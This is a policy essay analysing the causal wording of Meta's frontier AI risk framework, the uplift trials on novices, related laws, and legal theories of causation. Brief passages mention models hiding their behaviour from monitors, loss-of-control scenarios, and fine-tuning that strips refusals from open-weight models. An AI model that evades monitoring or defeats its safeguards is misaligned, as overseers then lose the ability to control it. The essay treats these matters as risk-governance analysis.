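Someone can fully accept the marginal approach and still reject the word "uniquely". Let *p₀* be the probability that attackers carry out a scenario in a given year if the developer withholds a model, and *p₁* the probability if the developer releases it. The marginal risk is the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, which an analyst can multiply by the expected harm. Meta's test for the critical class instead requires *p₀* to be zero or close to it, because the scenario must not occur without the model.

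Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and releasing a model raises its yearly probability from 2 to 6 per cent. The release adds 400 expected deaths a year, but the model isn't uniquely enabling, because the attack could happen without it. Now suppose another model raises the probability of a similar attack from zero to 0.01 per cent. That model is uniquely enabling but adds only one expected death a year. A company that cared only about added risk would worry far more about the first model.

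*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats marginal risk as a matter of degree. It first estimates the risk from attacks such as phishing and ransomware if criminals make no significant use of AI, then estimates how much risk full use of AI would add. The baseline is well above zero because criminals already carry out such attacks.

Other companies' policies also leave out the uniqueness condition. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives over existing tools, including open-weight models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material" uplift beyond other public research and tools. Either test could cover a model that makes an attack much more likely, even if the attack is possible without it.

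When NTIA described marginal risks as "unique", it meant risks particular to open-weight models as a kind of technology. Meta's 2024 comment used "uniquely" in the same way. Meta's 2025 framework applied the word to "this particular model", which is a much stricter condition. Meta did not need that condition to measure added risk, and its own "high" risk class does not include it.

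## The case that contributing to a catastrophe should be enough

A developer can ask whether its model would help cause a catastrophe without also asking whether the catastrophe depends on that model. Meta moved its policy in this direction on 7 April 2026, when it published a second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to the change log, "substantially contribute to" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for the high and critical classes. Under Meta's definition, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it.

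Suppose a gang uses a Meta model to plan and run a break-in, and could have used a rival's model with the same result. The break-in didn't depend on Meta's model, so the model did not uniquely enable it. It was still a material factor, because the gang used it for much of the planning and execution.

The contribution test also differs from a measure of marginal risk. Whether a model is a material factor depends on what it does for the attacker, which an evaluator can assess without estimating how likely the attack is with and without the release. The test still counts a release when an equally good substitute is already available, even though the marginal risk may then be close to zero.

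Defenders of marginal analysis would call that last result a mistake, since withholding the model protects nobody. But every developer with an equivalent model can make the same argument, and if they all do, no model is withheld. Under a contribution test, each developer has to judge its own model by what it can do, whatever the others have published.

Meta has not made this argument itself. In version 2, it promises to justify each modification in the change log, but the April entry lists the changes without reasons. A day later, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said it applied to open, API and closed deployments. (An API lets outside programmers send requests to a model that the developer hosts.) The post mentions neither the new causal test nor the new consequences.

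### The two versions compared

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: test | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to any threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |
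| Critical: consequence | Stop development | "Develop with Mitigations": continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High: test | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to execute one | Deployment could substantially contribute to any threat scenario |
| High: consequence | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations": deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
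| Moderate: test | The model would not give significant uplift | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario |
| Moderate: consequence | Release, with mitigations that depend on the results and the release plan | Deploy, on similar terms |
| "Net new" | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources | Nobody can currently bring it about with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
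| Models covered | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (introduction), or that exceed them (appendix) | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones; models likely to equal or surpass one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute; models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |

Version 2 lowers the bar for the high class in two ways. A model now only has to contribute to a scenario, and Meta only has to find that it *could* do so. Version 2 also closes the gap in the old table by placing a model that enables a scenario, though not uniquely, at least in the high class.

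Meta also changed when it assigns the class. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk now base the class on tests that typically use a version of the model without safeguards, and they assess the residual risk separately before deployment. Under version 1.1, a planned filter could keep a model out of the critical class. That is now possible only on the one route to that class that still includes the old mitigation clause.

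Version 2 of the framework also covers more models. Version 1.1 left out any model that trailed the best, but version 2 includes a model if it is likely to surpass Meta's own earlier ones in hacking, in chemistry and biology, or in loss of control. This third area is new and concerns people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. The broader coverage could matter as much as the new causal wording for a company whose models may not be the world's best.

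The list of threat scenarios grew from eight to twelve, and the four additions all concern loss of control. Some of the old scenarios also became easier to meet. In 2025, the first hacking outcome was a fully automated break-in at a company that follows best security practice. The 2026 scenario requires only that the target have security "typical for that class of environment" and that the model contribute substantially to compromising it. But the break-in must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

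### How far the consequences softened

When Meta lowered the threshold, it also made the consequences of reaching it milder. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". According to Meta's change log, the company can now proceed at every threshold once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The difference is smaller than the headings suggest. Under Version 1.1, Meta was also supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and it could release moderate-risk models, so a model with effective safeguards could have been released under either version. But the default has changed. A high-risk model used to stay in-house unless something improved, whereas a high-risk finding now starts work that is expected to end in deployment.

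Similarly, a critical finding would probably still interrupt development for a while, because Meta writes that the security a critical model needs, with very few people allowed near the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Meta gives two conditions for resuming and doesn't explain which one applies. The condition in the table is that catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", while the stricter one in the text below it is that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

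Whether a high-risk model can be released with open weights depends on what counts as a sufficient safeguard. When Meta tests the safeguards of a model it plans to publish, it commits to considering attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard. If they are right and Meta applies its standard strictly, no high-risk model could qualify for open release, and "deploy with mitigations" would amount to "do not release". If Meta accepts weaker evidence, the same row allows it to publish weights that it would have had to keep in-house under version 1.1.

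The one worked example of acceptable evidence on weapons is weak for this purpose. It uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's illustrative standard is that at least 80 per cent of responses are refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40 per cent under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to three in five of the attacks. Meta may demand more for riskier deployments, but it sets no figure for a model whose refusals somebody has trained away, which is the case that matters once the weights are public.

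Other safeguards may last longer. Meta lists filtering the training data among its protections. A person who downloads a filtered model would have to teach it the missing material, because switching off its refusals can't restore knowledge it never learned.

### Where "uniquely enable" survives

Meta still classes a model as critical if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The definition of "uniquely enabling" has not changed either.

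The phrase "uniquely enable" matters much less than it did, because a model now also counts as critical if it could substantially contribute to a scenario while Meta is still developing it. Meta's examples are dangers that arise during training or while engineers are building scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta also mentions theft of the weights, use inside the company and actions the model takes by itself. In 2025 the critical class was for models that made the largest difference to an attacker, but now it is mostly for models that are dangerous before anybody outside Meta has them.

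The argument that no model could ever be critical therefore fails against version 2, which no longer limits that class to uniquely enabling models. Critics can still apply the argument to the surviving clause alone. Even if they are right, a model that could uniquely enable a scenario could also substantially contribute to one, so it would be classed as at least high, and Meta would have to meet the same condition before deploying it.

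The clause also covers "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". It is hard to see how Meta could establish that a model is the essential controlling factor in an outcome it cannot adequately characterise. The sensible reading is that Meta now wants serious uncertainty to count against a model, which was not the case under version 1.1.

### A world without general-purpose AI

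The revised "net new" criterion may do more than the new verb to make the thresholds reachable. In 2025, existing tools could keep an outcome off Meta's list, and those tools might have included other companies' models. Once one developer had released a model able to run long scams from start to finish, cheap automated fraud might no longer have counted as net new for any developer. Meta's added wording, "but without access to general-purpose AI", keeps such an outcome on the list no matter how many models can help with it.

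The hacking scenarios follow the same approach. Each concerns an attack that takes "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI. This pre-AI baseline largely removes the worry about one that rises with every release.

However, Meta has not applied the change to its uplift studies, where the control group can still use existing AI models. In the earlier example of 100 novices, such a study would attribute five extra successes to the new model, while a comparison with a world without AI would attribute 25. Meta doesn't explain which figure should decide whether the model is a material factor.

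Version 2 doesn't rely on uplift studies alone. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says it will, where possible, compare results with a level of performance that would remove an existing bottleneck, such as that of a domain expert. That baseline doesn't shift when a rival releases a model. Version 2 therefore lets Meta hold its baseline steady, but it also leaves Meta a respectable method for reaching a lower estimate of uplift.

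A world without AI will also become harder to use as a baseline. As more software and laboratory work comes to rely on AI, researchers will have more trouble recruiting a realistic control group that works without it, and will increasingly have to estimate what people could have done without AI.

### The causal words in law

Legislators have mostly chosen words closer to "contribute" than to "uniquely enable". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful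 human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not require that the incident would have been impossible without the model.

SB 53 does exclude some help that an attacker could find elsewhere. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion covers information in a textbook or on a website, but not information that an attacker could get only from another company's AI model. California therefore left other AI models out of the baseline for information, and Meta did the same for outcomes three months later.

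The exclusion covers only information. A developer can rely on it when a model repeats a published procedure, but probably not when the model works out why one particular attempt at the procedure went wrong, because nobody has published that answer.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition that covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be "a substantial factor" in causing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that aligned much of it with California's law.

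The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess risks including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who seek weapons of mass destruction. This test compares the barriers with what they were before, but it is a matter of degree, so a model can meet it without being the only one that helps. Meta said the same month that it would not sign the Code.

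None of this legally bans releasing a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The law's causal wording determines which risks the framework must cover, but Meta's commitments on those risks depend largely on how Meta worded them.

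### How much is "material"?

The obvious objection is that Meta has replaced a test no model could meet with one whose meaning nobody can determine. Meta explains "substantially" by using "material", which is just as vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a model is a material factor if it saves a team of experts two weeks in a six-month project, or if it only translates a manual. Meta also varies its wording, asking in different places whether a model could "substantially contribute", "meaningfully contribute" or "materially enable", and it defines only the first.

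Courts apply words like these to harm that has already occurred, and they hear from both sides. But Meta's officers must apply them to attacks that nobody has attempted and that would use a product their own company wants to launch. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the class, and either of them may approve the deployment. A vague test applied by these officers could restrict releases as little as a strict test that no model meets.

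The best reply is that version 2 contains numbers, which version 1.1 did not. The numbers for hacking are the most developed. Meta first tests the model on simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A simple challenge has one target, few defences and a solution of a few steps. Meta measures pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category without hints, Meta concludes that it is no more than a moderate risk.

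This first test is fairly sensitive. If a model solves a challenge with probability *q* on each attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which reaches 75 per cent when *q* is about 13 per cent. A model that fails seven out of eight attempts at such challenges would be close to the threshold.

Once a model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not go ahead with the deployment until it has run harder tests. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm the rating:

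- the model gets through at least one realistic challenge on a corporate-scale network, from first entry to final objective, within ten attempts and without setting off the standard alarms;
- an agent built on the model produces working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in a popular piece of real software.

When Meta plans to publish a model's weights, the testers also fine-tune the model to bring out as much hacking ability as they can, so their results are closer to what an attacker could do after downloading it.

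These tests differ from the old rule in two ways. Nobody has to show that rival models are worse, so a model that reaches 75 per cent gets the provisional rating even if every competitor reached it a year earlier. The burden of proof also shifts to Meta, which has to produce further evidence before it can deploy. Similarly, for loss of control, Meta assumes that a model can hide its behaviour from its monitors unless Meta can rule this out with reasonable confidence.

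The numbers for loss of control are cruder. One checkpoint is the ability to consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Models that reach it undergo harder tests and are subject to illustrative limits on their conduct, such as a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Meta says it may revise these limits.

Most of the figures set the level below which Meta may stop investigating. Fewer help with the harder task of deciding whether a capable model has reached the "high" class. In Meta's second hacking example, a vulnerability is "critical" if exploiting it would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss, which someone has to judge. For scams, Meta promises to set a threshold for each capability but publishes none. For chemical and biological weapons, the published numbers concern refusals, and Meta's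 experts still decide how much scientific ability is too much.

So Meta has less discretion than before, but it still has some. Outsiders will at least see more of how Meta uses it, because the company has committed to publishing a preparedness report for every frontier release. Each report is to include Meta's evaluation results, the results of comparable models and its reasons for deploying, though Meta may redact trade secrets. Meta has also promised to update the report promptly if it later publishes the weights of a model it had released in closed form.

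At least one model has also probably reached the high class. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that its new model's chemical and biological capabilities were probably high-risk before safeguards, and then deployed the model inside Meta AI with mitigations.

### A framework with a newer name

Version 2 may already be out of date. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a model available to outside developers through an API, still applied it. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, with a link to a page about developing capable models responsibly.

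Meta states in the announcement that it evaluated the open-weight model under this framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not give the thresholds or the wording of the tests, so readers cannot tell from it whether the framework is version 2 under another name or a new set of rules, or whether "substantially contribute" is still the standard that an open-weight model has to stay below.

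## Whether help with part of an attack counts

A model that supplies only part of an attack could still reach the high class, which was enough to block its release, even if it could never reach the critical class. In the 2025 text, Meta explained "significant uplift" as significantly better performance on "key capabilities or tasks needed to produce a catastrophic outcome". A task is only one part of a scenario, so Meta could withhold a model that helped a great deal with a single task even if it didn't help with the rest.

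One of Meta's eight scenarios requires only partial help from a model. In it, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a new biological agent. A model that shortens the work by a year might fit that description, even if the group does everything else itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six companies, including Meta, used variations of the same biological threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. According to the Forum, a model can cross this threshold by meaningfully reducing the expertise, money or time these people need, even if it doesn't provide everything required for an attack. The Forum wanted companies to use the threshold mainly to trigger further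 assessment or safeguards, because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. Meta attached a more severe consequence to its threshold, which was to withhold the model.

### A model that fits no class

Partial help also raises the problem that Meta's table had no class for a model that enables a scenario a rival's model can also enable.

One could classify such a model as critical by ignoring the word "uniquely", but that would discard the definition in Meta's appendix. Classifying it as moderate by default would be absurd, because Meta could then justify releasing it by saying it was too useful to an attacker to count as high.

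A model that enables part of an attack is best placed in the high class, as the Future of Life Institute's summary implies. This is an interpretation, since Meta never addressed the case, but three passages support it. Meta called its thresholds "incremental levels of risk", so a model shouldn't drop off the scale by becoming more dangerous. When Meta restated its promise not to release high-risk models, it mentioned only significant uplift and left out the exclusion. Meta also expected to move some models from critical to high after finding further barriers to a catastrophe, so the high class had to allow for models that enable part of an attack. On this reading, Meta would keep any model that gives significant uplift in-house, whatever else the model can do.

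### Ways around the rule

The Center for AI Policy was right that Meta could miss a dangerous model by requiring all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, but that requirement did not apply to every test. Meta could also order deeper evaluation based on how a model compared with its reference class of similar models, and it used that evaluation to distinguish high from moderate risk. But Meta wrote only that this evaluation "may include" uplift studies, so a model with two of a scenario's three enabling capabilities might not get one.

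The word "all" also matters more for some scenarios than for others. Meta's published examples include three capabilities for the small untrained cell but only one, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, for a skilled, well-funded group trying to scale up production.

A second weakness is that Meta attached no number to "significant". The Frontier Model Forum found that every developer used "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and had to judge for itself what the word required. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, have since proposed a more specific threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they count uplift as material if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10 per cent of the measuring scale. It must pass both tests when people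 write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. The 10 per cent figure is somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a model has reached it.

The harm itself is harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive industry-wide thresholds from expected harm and concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support one. That excuses Meta from quantifying catastrophic risk, but not from specifying what result in an uplift study would count as significant.

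Finally, Meta could move a model from critical to high by adding another barrier to the framework. Most attacks have so many requirements that Meta could probably keep finding barriers to add until a model removed nearly all of them. The critics are therefore close to right about stopping development, because help with one part of an attack, even help that no other model could give, would seldom stop it for good. But Meta still could not release a model in the high class, so adding barriers did not make open weights possible.

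### An attack in five steps

An invented attack shows how much partial help can be worth. It has five steps, and an untrained group has a 30 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now a model raises the chance at one or more steps to 90 per cent:

| Steps raised to 90% | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
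| None | 0.24% |
| One | 0.73% |
| Two | 2.2% |
| Three | 6.6% |
| Four | 20% |
| Five | 59% |

Each improved step triples the total, but the first adds only half a percentage point while the last adds 39. If five developers each released a model that helped with a different step, the fifth release would look by far the worst, even though all five models had helped the attacker equally.

The three causal phrases treat the first improvement differently. The model does not seem to meet "uniquely enable", because some groups complete both the single step and the whole attack without it. But one of Meta's laboratory scenarios involves small cells that "can consistently execute" complex protocols. A group that succeeds 90 per cent of the time arguably fits that description, unlike one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If no other model offers the same help, this one uniquely enables consistent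 execution and would be critical, at least until Meta added one of the other four steps to the framework as a further barrier.

Under "significant uplift", a model's class depends on what Meta measures. Meta's table refers to performance on tasks, so a model that triples success at a necessary task should be classed as high. But Meta wrote elsewhere of uplift "towards realization of a catastrophic outcome". An official who looked only at the outcome would see a rise from 0.24 to 0.73 per cent and might class the model as moderate.

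The 2026 wording, "substantially contribute", is most naturally read as rating the model high. Two-thirds of the successful attacks would not have happened without the model, so its contribution is hard to call immaterial. An official could still object that the attackers completed four of the five steps themselves. Amazon's rule avoids that objection because it scores each stage of a plan separately, and a 60-point gain at one stage would be enough to count.

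The number of attempts matters too. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. If the model also doubles the number of groups that try, expected harm rises sixfold instead of threefold.

All these figures assume that the steps are independent, and real steps probably aren't. Anterola and colleagues define each step's probability among attackers who have completed the earlier ones, and they acknowledge neglecting correlation between stages. Multiplying probabilities defined this way is always valid, but multiplying probabilities measured across all attackers can give a badly wrong result.

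If one group in ten is skilled, with a 90 per cent chance at every step, and the rest have about a 23 per cent chance, the average stays at 30 per cent. The overall success rate, however, is 6 per cent instead of 0.24, and skilled groups account for nearly all the successes. Raising one step to 90 per cent for everyone then lifts the total only from 6.0 to 6.1 per cent, because the skilled groups were already at 90 per cent and the unskilled still usually fail at the other steps. Alternative routes also reduce the value of help. If attackers can complete a step in two independent ways, each with a 30 per cent chance, they already succeed at it 51 per cent of the time, and improving one route to 90 per cent raises that to 93 per cent.

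Correlation can also make partial help more valuable, if the help reaches the right person. An expert with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 10 per cent chance at the fifth will complete the attack 6.6 per cent of the time. A model that increases the chance at the fifth step to 90 per cent raises the chance of completing the attack to 59 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether easing a few steps matters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a model for designing proteins, rejects the view that a biological tool adds real risk only if it affects the chain of steps by itself. It judges that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier, though it calls this judgement subjective. It relies on *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which models a world with many weak actors and a few strong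 ones. In that model, a biological attack is most likely to come from a strong actor, even though strong actors are rare. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely attackers.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of how much language models help beginners, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 in the control group could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for misuse. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus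 from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

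The secondary measures mostly favoured the model group. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55 per cent of the control group, just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group also completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

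If 1.42-fold gains on three independent tasks multiplied, success at the whole sequence would rise 2.9-fold. The pooled analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold rise. Both estimates are very uncertain, and smaller gains on the harder tasks could explain the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that modest help always compounds.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* cites its main result as grounds for some confidence that there was no large effect, but that confidence can't be very strong. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

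A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Most of the difference arose on the second of three days, when three of five people in the model group succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining in the control group. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model group's favour about a quarter of the time.

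Models help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Assignment was only partly random, because the researchers alternated ten participants between the two conditions in a fixed order. The models dated from the same period as those in Active Site's trial, so newer models don't explain the much larger effect.

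A model can give expert-level instruction without materially improving the plans people write with it. In Amazon's study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with either an unreleased model or internet search alone, and specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. Gupta and colleagues report that the model gave some expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains but produced material uplift only in the radiological one. Uplift was smallest in biology. Amazon then changed the model's training and content moderation, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

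In all four studies, the control group had no access to a language model, whereas Meta's definition would let that group use existing ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to Meta's definition because its trial compared the company's Beam model with another model, Kimi K3. However, the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

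In Active Site's study, the success rate in cell culture was 14 percentage points higher with a model. Meta doesn't define "significant", so a manager could defend either answer on whether this is "significant uplift". Under Amazon's rule, the gain would be large enough but would narrowly miss statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and was statistically significant, though it might not be after a correction for testing several tasks.

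### What an average leaves out

A trial of this kind estimates the average effect on novices, but one success may be enough for a catastrophic attack. If a model enabled one novice in a hundred to finish the whole sequence, it would add less than one success among 77 participants, and no statistical test would detect the effect.

Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, although three of Meta's five chemical and biological scenarios concern highly skilled groups. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on measuring help to low-skilled people, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for helping experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, which is the situation of the attacker with one weak step. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier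 biology experience changed the models' effect, but they could test this only for cell culture and only among more or less beginners.

Even for novices, the trial may understate what models can do. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. Few finished even under these conditions, which is evidence of a barrier and surprised the specialists and forecasters who had expected 27 per cent of the model group to succeed.

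Some of that barrier came from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the hands-on work. The new analysis found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and that bad advice from a model was often why the others had not. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

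If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, the task would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may already have been more able, and it concerns only one of the three core tasks. But it means the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Their argument still needs to be tested in a trial with newer models.

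Such trials are slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models while it ran. METR therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than they expected. The post says this assumption fails for irreversible releases, so a developer that publishes weights would need the evidence before release.

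## Whether comparable models elsewhere stop any model from being unique

Even if a trial had shown that a model greatly helps novices, Meta could have left it out of its critical class because the novices might have used a different model. Whether an attacker can get the same help elsewhere depends on what rivals have released, so the answer differs between the company with the best model and everyone else. The critics assume that the same help is always available and that the scenario would then occur without the model in question. The second assumption raises a problem about causation that lawyers and philosophers have long studied.

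### The but-for test

Meta's 2025 definition of "uniquely enabling" is a version of the legal but-for test, under which something counts as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist meets this test, because the cyclist would not have been hurt if the driver had stopped.

The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where two or more causes are each sufficient for the outcome. In the textbook example, two fires approach a house, and either alone would have burned it down. Removing one fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire caused the loss.

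Suppose developers A and B each have a model that would let a small untrained group carry out an attack, and no other model would.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | No attack | Attack |
| **A releases** | Attack | Attack |

If A and B both release their models, the attack would still have happened had only one of them done so. Neither model is uniquely enabling, yet there would have been no attack if both companies had withheld their models.

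If A publishes its model while B's is still in training, A's model has no equal on that day and meets the test, but B's model, published a month later, does not. Both models fail the test only if both are already available or each company treats the other's planned release as certain. Meta defined its "net new" criterion by what people can "currently" do with "existing" tools, so the criterion did not allow Meta to count a rival's plans.

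### Remedies from law and philosophy

Courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway whose engine had started one of several fires that may have merged. The jury could hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Meta's 2026 wording, under which a model counts if it is "a material factor", closely resembles this test.

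The legal scholar Richard Wright gave a more exact test, known as the NESS test, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. One sufficient set for the burned house contains the first fire, the dry timber and the wind. Without the first fire, that set is no longer sufficient, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire was also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a set that contains it instead of the first.

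Suppose both developers have released their models and the attackers use A's. The attackers' intentions and materials are enough for the attack when combined with A's model, but not without it. A's model is therefore a cause of the attack, even though B's would have worked just as well. B's model is not a cause, because nobody used it and it was not part of any set of actual conditions sufficient for the attack.

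Wright designed the test for harm that has already happened, when a court can find out which model the attackers used. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have to ask whether, if someone used it for the attack, it would be a necessary part of what made the attack succeed. The answer doesn't depend on what rivals have released. But the test is far too broad, because the attackers' laptops and electricity supply would also pass it. Wright left it to other legal rules to decide which causes make someone responsible, and a release rule needs a similar filter, such as "material factor", though that term is vague.

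The philosopher Derek Parfit addresses the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Given what the other did, neither shooter made the victim's fate worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He calls it a mistake to think that only the effects of "this particular act" matter. Meta later used nearly the same phrase about models.

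This could make almost anyone responsible for almost anything, so Parfit limits the group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm had they all acted differently. A and B form such a group, which excludes a third developer whose model is too weak for the attack. For releases, the test is whether the scenario would occur if every developer with a sufficiently capable model withheld it. Meta's revised "net new" criterion is similar because it sets aside all general-purpose AI at once.

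Parfit's remedy is much weaker once A has published open weights. A can no longer act differently, so B would protect nobody by withholding its model. Wright's test supports the claim that B would still share responsibility for an attack carried out with its model. But a release threshold has to guide B's next decision, and on that question the defenders of marginal risk have the stronger argument.

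### Leaders and followers

A model with no equal in some dangerous ability can meet Meta's uniqueness test until a rival model matches it. Meta planned for having such a lead by promising to look for new threats before building any model it expected to go significantly beyond the current frontier.

Such leads do occur, but they may be short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began tracking leading models in 2023. If the two were equally useful for a given attack, whichever came out first was unique for less than a month.

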